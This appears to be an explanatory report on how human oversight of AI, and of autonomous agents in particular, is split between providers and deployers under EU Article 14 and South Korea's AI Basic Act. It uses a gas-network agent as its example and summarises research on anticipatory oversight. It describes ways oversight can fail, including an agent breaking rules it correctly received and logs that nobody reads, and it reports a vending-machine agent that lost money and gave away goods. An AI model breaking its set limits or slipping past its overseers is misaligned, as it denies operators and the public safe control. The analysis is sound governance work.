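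Each deployer would need someone who can describe a fault well enough for an engineer to investigate it. The supplier would need staff to answer 200 customers, and it might give the largest ones priority. When firms share a duty, each may also leave it to the other. To avoid this, the contract or the law could specify which firm must decide each question. For example, the supplier could decide whether to change the software, and the gas company could decide whether to keep using it in the meantime.

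#### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, regulates "high-impact AI", a category similar to the EU's high-risk systems. The category includes AI in areas such as energy, drinking water, healthcare, hiring and lending. The main duties fall on "AI business operators", meaning firms that develop AI and firms that offer products or services based on it. They must arrange human supervision of high-impact AI, manage its risks and, as far as technically possible, explain its results. The Act gives these duties to both kinds of firm but does not specify which designs the supervision and which carries it out.

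A company that only uses an AI system in its own work seems to count as a "user" under the Korean definitions, and users have no comparable duties. A Korean gas company that bought a shut-off system would then not have to appoint a competent overseer under this law, although gas safety rules might require one. This spares small deployers duties they may be unable to meet, but it leaves human supervision mainly to firms that are not present where the system is used.

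The penalties are also light. The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won, less than €20,000, and the government announced a grace period of at least a year for fines. A supplier in the cost example above would not spend €300,000 on a better design to avoid such a fine.

### What changes with AI agents?

An AI agent pursues a goal by choosing its own steps and using tools such as email, databases or control software. Suppose the gas company replaces its shut-off system with an agent that has to keep the pressure stable overnight. The agent reads the sensors, adjusts valves, books repair crews and writes to customers. It takes 400 actions a night, and nobody has listed them in advance.

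*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. An agent that controls gas valves probably would be high-risk, at least if its failure endangered people.

#### Does Article 14 assume that people can follow and undo what a system does?

Article 14(4) calls for overseers to interpret a system's output and to override or reverse it. To do so, they must be able to follow the system's behaviour and, at least for a while, undo it. An agent can make both difficult. Each valve movement may look harmless, while twenty of them together leave a district without gas. A controller can reopen a valve but cannot retract a message telling 5,000 customers to leave their homes.

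A participant in *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a discussion on the European Commission's online forum, writes that the provisions on overriding and stopping a system depend on there being a period in which intervention still works. A log can prove that somebody pressed the override button, but often not that the system's action was still reversible at that moment. The participant argues that designers have to build in a way to record this, because nobody can reconstruct it later from ordinary logs.

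Gardhouse and colleagues extend the argument to the whole Act. In their view, the Act assumes that a system has clear limits when a firm starts using it, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each firm in the chain has a distinct role. They argue that agents make all three assumptions less reliable and widen the information gaps between the maker of the model, the provider of the agent and the deployer.

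One of their examples shows how much an agent's performance can depend on where it is used. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending machine in its office. Claude lost money and sold metal cubes below cost. Newer models and better oversight tools, including a second AI agent as chief executive, improved the results there substantially. At the headquarters of the Wall Street Journal, the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. Agents have improved since, but a provider that tests one only on its own premises may still learn little about how it will behave among a customer's staff.

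#### Oversight in advance

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, accept that watching an agent step by step does not work. If a controller spent ten minutes on each of the gas agent's 400 actions, the checks would take almost 67 hours a night. Checking only the overall results each morning is feasible but may be too late. They propose moving much of the oversight to before the agent acts.

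The person in charge writes what they call a "normative agenda", a set of rules, limits and values for the agent, with conditions under which it must hand over to a person. Afterwards, that person inspects the logs and the agent's reasons for its choices, and improves the agenda for the next run. For the gas agent, it might say:

- keep the pressure within 5% of its normal value;
- never cut off the hospital without approval;
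- put the supply to homes before saving money;
- call the controller if two sensors disagree or if three valves have closed within ten minutes.

The controller still has to answer the calls during the night. If 5% of the agent's actions need approval because they can't be undone, that is 20 approvals a night. At ten minutes each, they take three hours and 20 minutes, which one person can manage.

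Baum and colleagues argue that such oversight can meet Article 14, since it still reduces risks from a system in use. That is plausible for the article's aim, but the specific abilities in Article 14(4) remain a problem. A good agenda does not by itself let anyone stop the agent safely halfway through a repair, so the provider would also have to supply that ability.

Writing the agenda may be harder than monitoring the system. A manager who delegates to an employee relies on years of shared experience and can ask whether the employee sees why a rule matters. An agent has no such experience of the company, and Baum and colleagues note that a conversation with it may not change how it behaves. The gas company therefore has to write down expectations that its staff have never needed to put into words. Baum and colleagues compare the problem to a self-driving car that reacts correctly to every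 pedestrian but ignores its owner's wish to arrive safely rather than quickly.

They also describe four places where the method can fail: specification, translation, compliance and inspection. At the gas company, a manager might forget to protect a care home. The software might turn "protect vulnerable customers" into a list of only hospitals. The agent might break a rule it had received correctly. Or nobody might read the logs. Preventing the first and last failures would mainly be the deployer's job, and preventing the middle two would mainly be the provider's.

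#### Who would have to act?

Agents change what each division of duties asks of the two firms:

| Division | The provider would have to | The deployer would have to |
|---|---|---|
| Provider specifies, deployer carries out | State which limits customers must set, and test the agent within a permitted range | Fill in the local limits, answer the agent's calls and read the logs |
| More built-in measures | Program fixed limits and block irreversible actions until somebody approves them | Choose an agent whose limits suit the site, and staff the approvals |
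| Oversight run by the provider | Watch the agents of all its customers and intervene | Supply local knowledge, and keep somebody on site who can take over |
| Shared duties with feedback | Revise the limits when reports show a pattern | Report failures and near misses, and approve changes that affect the site |

In the first row, the deployer helps to specify oversight as well as carry it out, because only the gas company knows which customers depend on their heating and how far the pressure may fall on a cold night. Article 14(3) allows this if the provider identifies "set these limits before use" as the measure and the deployer supplies the values.

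However, the provider cannot leave the choice completely open. An agent with ten settings and three options for each has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible combinations, and no provider will test them all in realistic conditions. The provider will have to offer a smaller range that it has tested. A deployer that goes beyond that range may face risks nobody has assessed.

Small firms would again find this hardest. A supplier can give them a ready-made agenda, which may be good enough for ordinary nights. But the supplier wrote it for a typical gas network, so someone at the company has to recognise where their own network differs. If nobody there can do that, the company could let the agent book repair crews and draft letters for a person to send, but not let it operate the valves.
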